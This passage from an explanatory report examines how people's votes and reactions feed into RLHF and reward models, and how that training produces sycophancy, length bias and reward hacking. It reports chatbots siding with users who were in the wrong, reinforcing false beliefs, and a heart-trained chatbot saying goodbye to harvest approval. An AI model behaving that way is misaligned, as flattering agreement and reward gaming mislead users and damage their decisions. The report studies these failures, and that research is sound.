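ln(odds that a person prefers A) = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each φ (phi) is 1 if answer A shows more of that feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if there is no difference. Each α (alpha) is the weight people seem to give the feature. With these weights, the formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that weren't used to fit them, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

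No single feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. LMSYS found about the same advantage for an answer one standard deviation longer. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, but the crowdworkers also rewarded truthfulness.

An answer that matches the user's belief isn't sycophantic if the belief is correct, though. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) accounted for this by using a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it. In a check on 299 answers, its judgments matched those of the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

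They applied it to HH-RLHF, to votes from Chatbot Arena and to Community Alignment, a newer collection of choices by people in five countries. For each, they calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
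| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. The overall figures are small, and the two answers in a pair were most often equally agreeable, but the conclusion doesn't fit Chatbot Arena very well. The largest gap there is for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader had judged invalid, where agreement does the most harm. Chatbot Arena voters' preference for agreement was also about twice as strong when the stakes were high as when they were low.

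In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred answers that resisted such claims. They were doing a task designed to study different values, whereas an Arena visitor simply picks a favourite. The questions and models also differed, so it isn't clear how much of the contrast comes from the raters.

### Being told you were right

The effect of agreement is easier to see when people ask about their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of them, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

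They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half got a chatbot instructed to take their side, and half got one instructed to oppose them.

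After the live conversations, people who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or try to make things better. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies about half a point higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In the imagined conflicts, people's judgments of themselves changed more, and they showed a similar preference for the approving reply. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, in which 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

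No chatbot in the experiments offered tactful honesty, so the results don't establish that people prefer flattery to it. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Anyone might give such an adviser a low rating. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval.

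Nobody knew who had been in the wrong in the live conversations, either. The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants were probably right to stand their ground. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, so the ratings don't show which kind they would have chosen in a side-by-side vote, where a flattering answer might look shallow next to a critical one.

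Even so, the participants didn't seem to notice that the approving chatbot was biased. They called it "objective", "fair" and "honest" about as often as others used those words for the disapproving one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites further research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them less biased.

### Thumbs up, then regret

People in an experiment know that someone is studying them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and outside researchers, instead examined ordinary use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. (Sharma also led the 2023 study of sycophancy.) It looked for signs of what the researchers call disempowerment, which is when a conversation leads people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't their own, or act against their values.

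A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 so that the researchers didn't have to read users' private chats. The most common severe risk, that Claude would distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. This risk arose most often because Claude agreed with something the user already believed, such as an elaborate theory about being under surveillance. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

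To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 others that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true in every subject area, so the difference can't be only because people rate chats about relationships more generously than chats about code.

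When the harm had apparently already happened, ratings differed by the type of harm. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave higher ratings than average. Some had ended relationships or sent angry messages because of the belief, and most of them continued to hold it. Ratings were far below average where the conversation showed that people had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had written for them, and some of these people later wrote, "It wasn't me."

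Part of this split comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They recognised regret by remarks such as "I regretted it instantly", and someone who writes that is unlikely to click thumbs up. They recognised a new false belief by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which already express satisfaction. The researchers also saw only what users reported in the same conversation, so they missed anyone who regretted a message later and didn't return to say so. Nobody knows how these users would have rated a more careful reply.

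### Mistakes that readers can't spot

People may choose a worse answer because they can't tell that it's wrong, because they don't take the time to find out, or because they want something other than accuracy. The way to collect better judgments depends on the reason. Paying people to read for longer won't help if they don't know enough to catch a mistake, and hiring specialists won't stop users from liking answers that flatter them.

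Sharma, Tong and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Crowdworkers then chose between an answer that explained why the user was wrong and an answer that agreed with the user. To make the false answers persuasive, the researchers had a model write 4,096 drafts of each and used a reward model to choose the best. The crowdworkers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no personal reason to want agreement, and they couldn't look anything up. When they chose a false answer, the most likely cause was that they couldn't tell it was false.

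People usually chose the true answer, but less often as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. We would expect this if they were trying to find the truth and sometimes failing. The lay readers in the study by Shekar and colleagues, who trusted medical answers that physicians doubted, may have had the same difficulty.

But inability can't explain why crowdworkers were so lenient towards answers like the one about coffee and Floga, because people don't need medical training to doubt that ten cups of coffee will relieve stress.

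### Two seconds per vote

Surge AI argues that long answers, bold headings and emojis can win votes on Arena because voters "spend two seconds skimming" before clicking their favourite. Surge sells human evaluation to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in persuading them that free votes from the public are worthless.

One of its examples is a vote for an answer claiming that a nine-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. The voter could have checked this with a calculator in under a minute but apparently didn't.

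Surge also says it examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who judged them or how it counted ties. If voters had flipped coins, Surge would have disagreed with about half of their choices, so the figure implies that the votes contain no information about quality. That is hard to believe, because RSI Arena collected votes in much the same way and its votes broadly agreed with the benchmarks, which random votes wouldn't.

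Surge gives no measurements for the two seconds either, and other studies suggest that haste is only part of the problem. RSI Arena threw out votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers, and the remaining voters still strongly favoured longer answers. Hosking and colleagues tested their crowdworkers' attention by including answers to a different question, and the crowdworkers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. They were clearly reading, but noticing that an answer is about the wrong subject takes much less effort than checking its facts.

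Wu and Aji made their crowdworkers wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Most people need closer to a minute to read two 100-word answers, so the delay was too short even for careful reading. The experts spent about two minutes on each comparison and penalised major errors far more heavily than the crowdworkers did. They were probably also better educated, so time may not fully explain the difference. Still, members of the public in *Healthy LLMs?* had about as long for each question on health guidance, and got most of them right using a search engine. Many people can find the right answer to everyday questions like these if they have a reason to look.

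### Asking only about accuracy

Wu and Aji collected separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language from crowdworkers and GPT-4. GPT-4's judgments of accuracy improved a good deal, but the crowdworkers' didn't improve significantly. The crowdworkers had apparently missed many of the errors. If they had noticed the errors and simply cared more about detail or style, their judgments should have improved when they were asked only about accuracy.

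People may also find it hard to judge accuracy separately from an answer's other qualities. When Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong question, crowdworkers marked them down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance. An answer to the wrong question can still be factually correct, and the instructions had told crowdworkers to judge the facts regardless of the question. The researchers suspect that people first form a general impression, which then influences their other judgments.

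It is much more plausible that people want something other than accuracy when they seek advice about their own lives. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment had eight rounds of conversation in which to think, and they knew more about their own conflicts than any expert could, so haste and ignorance of the facts can't explain much of their preference for the approving chatbot. In the Claude conversations, too, users with distorted beliefs often asked for confirmation and rarely tested whether those beliefs were true.

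But people can want to hear that they were right without knowingly choosing flattery over the truth. The participants called the approving chatbot fair, so most of them probably thought they were getting good advice. In such cases, people miss the bias partly because they like what they are hearing. This makes it harder to fix the problem by telling raters to value accuracy, because they may believe they already do.

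### What length can tell a reader

Defenders of public votes can reply that people often have good reasons to prefer longer and better-organised answers. Wu and Aji's experts preferred a correct 100-word answer to a correct 50-word one by about as much as the crowdworkers did, and the longer answer had room for more advice. Wu and Aji also note that their criteria for a good answer included level of detail, so raters who favoured length were partly following instructions.

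An explanation can also make a true answer more convincing. In the experiment with misconceptions, Sharma, Tong and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an early version of Anthropic's chatbot. It rated the persuasive false answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually rated it above the false answer, though for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the false answer higher 45% of the time. These were a model's ratings, but reasons also give a human reader more information for judging an answer.

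Even difficult language can be a useful sign of accuracy. When Hosking and colleagues told models to write like experts, with long words and technical terms, the researchers themselves counted fewer factual errors in the answers. A reader who knew nothing about the subject and trusted the more sophisticated answer would have been right more often than wrong.

Confidence was a worse guide in the same experiment. In ordinary life, people who know a subject tend to speak about it more confidently, so trusting them makes some sense. The assertive models sounded sure only because the researchers had told them to. Length can mislead readers in the same way, since GPT-4 needed no extra knowledge to write 100 words of bad advice about stress instead of 50. Length and confidence help readers only as long as good answers are more likely than bad ones to be long or confident. Training a model to write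 longer or sound more certain, without making it more accurate, weakens that connection.

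## How do votes and reactions from public use become training data?

Developers often unintentionally train models to write longer answers or sound more certain. If people tend to choose long, confident answers, a model trained on their choices learns to write them. Meta has published two detailed accounts of training models on choices and reactions from its own apps, and both describe failures and successes.

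### From comparisons to a trained assistant

RLHF usually starts with a model that has already learned to answer questions by imitating examples. The developer has it write two answers to each of many prompts and asks someone to choose the better one.

The developer then trains a reward model on these choices. It takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and produces a score, *r*(*x*, *y*). For each choice, a computer adjusts the reward model to reduce

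loss = −ln σ(*r*(*x*, chosen answer) − *r*(*x*, rejected answer))

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). The function σ (sigma) turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person picks the first answer. With equal scores the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the reward model gave it an 88% chance and the loss is only 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13.

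This is the Bradley–Terry model again, but a reward model uses it to score single answers instead of whole AI models. The reward model can also score new answers that nobody has judged.

In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a computer adjusts the assistant to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

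KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved from the starting one. It is the average of ln(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model) over answers the new model writes. It is zero if nothing has changed.

The number β (beta) sets how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. If training balanced score against this penalty perfectly, and one answer scored one point more than another, the ratio of their probabilities would grow by a factor of e^(1/β). That factor is about 2.7 for a β of 1 and about 22,000 for a β of 0.1.

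Developers include the penalty because a reward model is most reliable on answers like the ones people have judged. Without it, the assistant could drift towards strange answers that score well only because the reward model wasn't trained on people's judgments of similar answers. But the penalty only limits how much the assistant changes, whether it becomes more accurate or more flattering.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the later of Meta's two reports, uses a variant of this method. The researchers had the assistant write several answers to each prompt and trained it towards those that scored better than the rest. The penalty's reference point was a moving average of earlier versions, so the assistant could gradually move further from where it began.

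They also used a simpler method called rejection sampling. A model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer adds the highest-scoring one to the training examples if it scores above a threshold. The assistant then learns by imitating these answers, much as DeepSeek's model in RSI Arena learned from copies of winning answers.

### Paid annotators and users

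Paid annotators working from written guidelines, such as the contractors behind InstructGPT, have usually made the choices in RLHF. The developer decides which prompts annotators see and can ask them to explain a problem or rewrite a bad answer. Nie and colleagues filtered out pairs of answers that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would be less likely to learn those differences.

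*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta's earlier report, objects that annotators don't represent the people who use the product. An annotator who compares the two headache answers doesn't have a headache and can only guess what someone who does would find helpful. Users know what they wanted, but they rarely give a developer data as tidy as an annotator's. They normally see one answer instead of two, follow no guidelines, and can leave without reacting.

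The missing second answer made little difference in one experiment. Han and colleagues took a public set of paired choices from Anthropic, discarded one answer from each pair at random, and labelled the other "accepted" or "rejected". A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs at predicting which of two answers people preferred. With more than 100,000 examples, the difference almost disappeared. However, every answer in this experiment was labelled, unlike in a live product, where most answers get no rating.

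Annotators' choices are noisy too. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of answers, then tested reward models on a randomly chosen annotator's verdicts and on pairs where all three had agreed. On single verdicts, accuracy was 59% before training and 59–60% afterwards, so the training seemed almost useless. On unanimous verdicts, accuracy rose from 67% to about 71%. Training on single verdicts worked about as well as training on unanimous ones, probably because many random disagreements cancelled out.

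These annotators were judging which answer was more engaging, though. Nie and colleagues warn that tasks needing factual precision may require stricter agreement.

### Public collections and private chats

Researchers outside the big companies mostly work with public collections. Some of these, such as HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and the votes that Arena has released, contain explicit choices. Companies with models on Arena also receive data that it doesn't publish, and large companies receive far more of it than small ones.

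Other collections, such as WildChat, contain only conversations, so researchers have to infer what a user thought of an answer from clues in the next message, such as a correction or a request to explain. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such clues in WildChat and a set of LMSYS conversations. They trained models on what the user had asked for as well as on whether the user seemed pleased, although a request for clarification doesn't include the knowledge needed to provide it. The training improved answers to the short questions in MT-Bench, but not to the longer and more complex ones in WildBench.

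The largest collections are private. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* tells users that the company may train on their ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, sharing is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts. Temporary chats are exempt, but people in a programme for sensitive security work may have those sessions used even with the setting off.

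Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it would ask users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats. It keeps the data for up to five years if they agree and for 30 days if they don't. Anthropic presented this as a choice, which users had to make to keep using Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Previously, Anthropic trained on chats only if users turned the setting on.

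Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, in its October 2026 edition, ties training to a setting called "Keep activity". All three companies have separate rules for chats that a user comments on or rates:

| Company | Ordinary consumer chats | Chats with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May be training data unless the user opts out | The whole conversation may be training data, even after opting out |
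| Anthropic | May be training data if the user's setting allows it | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Google | May be training data while "Keep activity" is on | With the setting off, Google still receives the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats |

Under the rule in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a person who has refused to share chats can still release a whole conversation by clicking Claude's thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. From people who opt out, the companies therefore mostly get conversations that pleased or annoyed someone enough to click.

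OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business accounts from their training data by default. This leaves out many people who use a chatbot for work and may know enough to notice its mistakes.

A developer can train on users' chats without training on their approval, by using the chats as a source of realistic questions and having other people judge the answers. Google tells users that its reviewers look for answers that are "low quality, inaccurate or harmful" and suggest better ones. Meta's reports describe what happens when a developer also tries to learn from users' reactions.

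### Training on hearts

In Meta's AI chatbot, users can press and hold an answer to add a heart. Han and colleagues wanted to train a model whose answers would get more hearts. They admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes", but they also checked whether hearts were associated with users returning. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For someone with an otherwise even chance of returning, that is the difference between 50% and about 52%. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. The researchers adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already liked it may have both given more hearts and returned more often.

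Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart, so Han and colleagues raised the share to 10% in their training set of a million messages. Each example contained the answer, up to ten turns of the conversation, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for no heart. The resulting reward model estimated the probability that an answer would get a heart.

The reward model scored a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. It also predicted the effects of new chatbots well. Meta had tested ten earlier versions in A/B tests, live experiments that give randomly chosen users different versions. The model's average scores for these versions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts. However, none of the ten had been trained to earn hearts.

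Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3. Each used a reward model for helpfulness with weight 0.7 and one for safety with weight 0.3, both trained on annotators' choices. The weight on hearts was 0 in one version, 0.1 in another and 0.3 in the third. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Result | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
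|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers, roughly | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The two trained versions earned 9.7% and 28% more hearts. The 28% gain is too large to be due to chance, but the 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million answers. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats each prompt as independent even though one person may send many.

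Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts grew. Han and colleagues report drops of 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a Bradley–Terry scale because it has no natural zero. Under the loss formula, a gap of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the original version to the one with the most weight on hearts about 56% of the time. Safety got worse by about the same amount at both weights. Han and colleagues write at one point that the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but these figures don't support that.

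The safety problem arose partly because users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when it should refuse. The reward model therefore tended to give proper refusals low scores. Filtering out such examples helped only slightly. Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract the problem, but violations still rose.

### "Bye! Sending Love!"

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. As a result, the new versions of the model trained on this data said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

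In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the higher-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the version with a weight of 0.3 said goodbye, then repeated it after each further message. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose.

The heart model correctly predicted, though, that users would give these chatbots more hearts. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two versions, and both figures lie within the margins of error of the live results. The mistake was treating a heart as a sign that the answer before it was good.

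Length was not a factor either, because Han and colleagues had made sure that their reward model barely favoured long answers. The trained versions' answers stayed within 2% of the original length but became more cheerful in tone and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

When Han and colleagues read the messages with hearts, they found that some were factual answers that users seemed to think were correct. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it would probably help only with tone and style. A user who hearts an answer for giving the right date of a treaty is approving its accuracy, but a model that learns from many such hearts can pick up the tone of the answers much more easily than the historical facts.

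Han and colleagues kept the weight on the heart score low to limit how often the chatbot said goodbye. They also suggested counting the heart score only when an answer was already helpful enough. In their experiment, each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model did not lower the score when the chatbot said goodbye to someone who had just arrived.

### Fifteen versions of a companion

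The second report concerns a different product, the AI characters that people create and chat with for fun or company on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues distinguish these characters, whose users aren't mainly looking for correct answers, from assistants that people expect to be knowledgeable and truthful.

The researchers produced 15 versions of the model behind the characters between January 2024 and April 2025, starting from Llama 3.1. After each release, they collected new conversations and judgments, updated the reward models and trained the next version. Data went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on annotators' live chats up to September 2024 predicted their choices in a November batch with 50% accuracy, the same as chance. After the researchers added chats from that batch to the training data, accuracy on other chats from the batch rose to 63%.

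They compared eight released versions with their predecessors in week-long A/B tests, and seven improved engagement. They measured it in two ways:

- Engagement breadth is the average share of the test period's days, or other intervals, on which a user was active. The best version raised it by 8.8%.
- Engagement depth is the average amount of activity among people who used the product at all. The best gain was 19.4%.

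Depth can rise without anyone using the product more. If one person chats for 2 minutes and another for 20, the average is 11 minutes. If the first person stops using the product, the average rises to 20. Reporting breadth as well helps expose this, but neither figure measures whether the extra chatting benefited anyone. Not all of the growth came from better answers, either. For example, letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%.

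The characters also improved in ways that users would probably want. The share of answers that broke a character's instructions, as judged by an LLM, fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Needless refusals in conversations with users fell from over 20% to under 5% across the project.

However, version 7 did worse than the standard Llama model on tests with answer keys. It scored 79.5% on MMLU, compared with 83.6% for the standard model, and 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0%. Version 7 came before the public launch, so public reactions can't explain the drop. Training a model for social chat may be enough to weaken its mathematics, even when ordinary training data is mixed in, as it was here.

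### Why Meta stopped short of training on reactions

Nie and colleagues based most of their reward on annotators' choices. They also trained models to predict five reactions from users: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and another message within ten minutes. The predictors for thumbs-up and for another message seemed the most reliable, and their scores broadly agreed with the annotators' preferences. Even so, Nie and colleagues decided against using the predictors directly in reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

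People often give feedback late in a conversation. If a chatbot asks a useful question and then gives a good answer, they tend to reward only the answer. A reward model trained on their votes therefore gives the question a low score and favours a chatbot that gives a long reply straight away. For the woman with the headache, a question about how suddenly the pain began could be the most important message in the conversation.

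People also tend to click feedback buttons at the end of a chat, when both sides are exchanging thanks and compliments. Nie and colleagues connect this with the flattery OpenAI found in ChatGPT after adding users' thumbs ratings to its training.

The share of positive reactions differs between kinds of conversation. Suppose romantic role-play gets nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, while requests for pictures get equal numbers of each. A reward model could predict many reactions correctly by recognising romantic conversations, without learning what makes an answer good. An assistant might then raise its score by sounding more romantic.

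The mood of the earlier conversation also affects how people react to the latest answer. Someone who has enjoyed the last half hour may give a thumbs-up to a dull reply. Nie and colleagues found that their reward models gave too much weight to this earlier mood and too little to the answer being scored.

They therefore used the two predictors only as extra scores in rejection sampling, where the reward model can pick only from a handful of answers a model has already written. This limits how much the reward model can change the assistant's behavior.

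### Version 12

Version 12 was the only release that clearly disappointed Nie and colleagues. It raised engagement breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%, although the reward model had predicted a great success. The model rated version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons based on users' conversations, whereas successful versions usually won 50–65%. In comparisons based on conversations with Meta's own testers and staff, version 12 won only 43.7%.

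Nie and colleagues concluded that training had fitted the assistant too closely to the reward model's predictions of what users liked. The new answers were unlike those the reward model had scored reliably, so its scores were no longer a good measure of what users liked. The researchers now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two comparisons, as a warning. The threshold is based on only a few releases, so another company might need a different one.

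They cite this failure as one reason they kept the reaction predictors out of reinforcement learning. But their main reward came from annotators, whose preferences a reward model can also misjudge. Version 12 is therefore a warning about optimizing any learned score too far. It is weaker evidence that users' reactions are worse than annotators' choices.

Emojis became more common around the same time, but their use had also jumped in version 11, which raised depth by 18.2%. A later experiment showed that a habit users once rewarded can persist after the reward for it is gone. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, so using them could not increase the assistant's reward. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the assistant was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations. Some of those messages came from previous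 versions of the model.

### Who reacts, when, and to what

Several of these problems are examples of selection bias. The answers that get a reaction aren't a random sample of all the answers people read, and the people who react aren't a random sample of users. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a person may be satisfied with an answer and do nothing, and that some answers are much more likely than others to provoke a reaction.

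If only satisfied users give hearts, then

share of answers with a heart = share of users satisfied × share of satisfied users who react

Suppose 10,000 people get a correct answer to a tax question. It satisfies 9,000 of them, and one in a thousand of those adds a heart, for a total of nine. Another 10,000 people get an affectionate goodbye. It satisfies only 6,000, but one in a hundred of those adds a heart, for a total of 60. A reward model trained to count a missing reaction as disapproval will score the goodbye far above the tax answer, although fewer people liked it.

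Collecting more hearts won't correct this. With ten million people in each group, the goodbye would still get almost seven times as many. An A/B test won't correct it either. Meta assigned users to its versions at random, so the test shows that the training caused the 28% rise in hearts, but not whether more people were satisfied or satisfied people had become more likely to tap the screen.

Hearts favour answers that end a conversation, while a score based on whether the user sends another message within ten minutes favours answers that keep it going. People may write again because they are enjoying themselves or because the answer was wrong and they want it fixed. If the woman with the headache reads the short answer and calls an ambulance, she will probably stop typing, and a developer using this score would record the best possible outcome as a failure.

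Ratings can miss the worst mistakes because people usually give a heart shortly after reading an answer, before anything has come of it. The woman might thank the chatbot for telling her that she could wait until morning, but if she became seriously ill overnight, she would be unlikely to go back and change her rating.

A developer could correct the tax example by dividing each group's hearts by its reaction rate, which gives 9/0.001 = 9,000 and 60/0.01 = 6,000. In practice nobody knows these rates, because that would require knowing how many silent users were satisfied. Standard methods for learning from positive examples and silence often assume the rate is the same for every answer, but in this example the rates differ.

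Asking users directly would help, but Liu and colleagues note that it can disrupt the conversation. A company could limit the disruption by asking a small random sample and using their replies to estimate how often satisfied people stay silent. Most of them would have to reply, or the survey would have the same bias as the hearts. The company would also have to wait before asking, because the woman with the headache might sincerely say she was satisfied if asked that night.

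## What happens to accuracy when a model is trained for approval?

Even if a company solved these problems and knew exactly how much people approved of each answer, it would still be training the model for approval. The effect on accuracy would depend on how approval and accuracy are related among the answers the model might give.

### Picking the best-liked of 16 answers

A chatbot writes 16 answers to a question, and the developer trains it to imitate the one people like best. In this example, people's approval of an answer is the sum of its accuracy and its persuasive features, such as length, warmth and confidence, and both follow a bell curve across answers. The figures below are in standard deviations of accuracy, measured from the chatbot's average answer.

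The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the two parts of approval are independent and each has a variance of 1, approval has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The winning answer's approval is therefore 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above average, and half of this gain, 1.25, is accuracy. A developer who could see accuracy directly and picked the most accurate answer would have gained 1.77, so choosing by approval improves accuracy less, but it still makes the chatbot a good deal more accurate.

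Now let *s* be the spread of the persuasive features compared with that of accuracy, and let ρ be the correlation between the two. Then

change in accuracy = 1.77 × (1 + ρ*s*) / √(1 + *s*² + 2ρ*s*)

Accuracy falls by about 0.2 if persuasive features vary twice as much as accuracy and correlate with it at −0.6. The top of the fraction is then 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the bottom is √2.6, or about 1.61.

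| Spread of persuasive features | Correlation with accuracy | Change in approval | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | +3.06 | +1.53 |
| 1 | 0 | +2.50 | +1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | +3.95 | +0.79 |
| 2 | −0.5 | +3.06 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | +2.85 | −0.22 |

Approval rises in every row, and it rises more in the last row than in the second, so a developer who looked only at approval would think that the chatbot whose accuracy fell had improved more. Choosing from more answers makes this worse. With 1,000 answers instead of 16, the 1.77 becomes 3.24 and accuracy falls by 0.40.

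Accuracy falls only if ρ, the correlation between accuracy and persuasive features, is below −1/*s*, where *s* is the spread of persuasive features divided by the spread of accuracy. This can't happen if persuasive features vary no more than accuracy does, because no correlation is below −1. So a preference for persuasive answers makes a chatbot less accurate only if persuasive features vary more than accuracy and conflict with it fairly strongly.

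How much approval conflicts with accuracy probably depends on the question. A wrong treaty date is no more pleasant to read than the right one, so the correlation between pleasantness and accuracy should be near zero there. For the woman with the headache, only a false answer would be comforting, because the true one is frightening. The same training could therefore make a chatbot more accurate about treaties and less accurate about headaches.

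### Where the reward favours agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version of this rule that doesn't assume bell curves and covers both RLHF and picking the best of several answers. Roughly, training makes a feature more common if, among the answers the model would already have given, those with the feature tend to score higher.

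Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, and these answers score one point higher than the ones that correct the user. Under the RLHF formula with β at 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, from 0.25 to 0.68, so the model now agrees about 40% of the time. With β at 0.1, it would agree almost always. But if the model had never agreed with mistaken users before training, it still wouldn't afterward, because the formula only multiplies the existing odds.

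Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a false belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer while saying they were unsure. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for about 30–40% of the questions.

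They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest. Reward models favoured the truth on most of these questions, even though people's choices show some preference for agreement. But the one fully RLHF-trained model in the comparison was more sycophantic than the version before RLHF, so favouring the truth on most questions didn't guarantee a less sycophantic model.

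Shapira and colleagues also suggest, but haven't tested, that sycophancy may get worse when the person who asks a question also judges the answers, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that share it. Arena's voters and users who click thumbs-up usually judge answers to their own questions, whereas paid annotators often don't.

### Scores that rise while answers get worse

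In the calculation with 16 answers, accuracy goes either up or down, and more selection moves it further in the same direction. In practice, training can raise accuracy at first and lower it later. Shapira and colleagues show that a few answers with extremely high scores are enough to cause this reversal.

A hypothetical chatbot corrects a mistaken user in half of its answers and agrees in the other half. The reward model gives every correction 1 point. It gives most agreeing answers 0, but one in 20 is so charming that it gets 3. Agreeing answers average only 0.15 points, so if the developer keeps the highest-scoring of 4 answers, it will be a correction 85% of the time. With 16 answers this falls to 67%, and with 100 it falls to 8%, because a set that large nearly always includes a charming agreeing answer.

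Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had measured a curve of this shape four years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT work in place of human judges. They used its scores to label which answer in each pair was better, and trained much smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained GPT-3 models to score well with the small reward models, and used the large one to check whether the answers were really improving.

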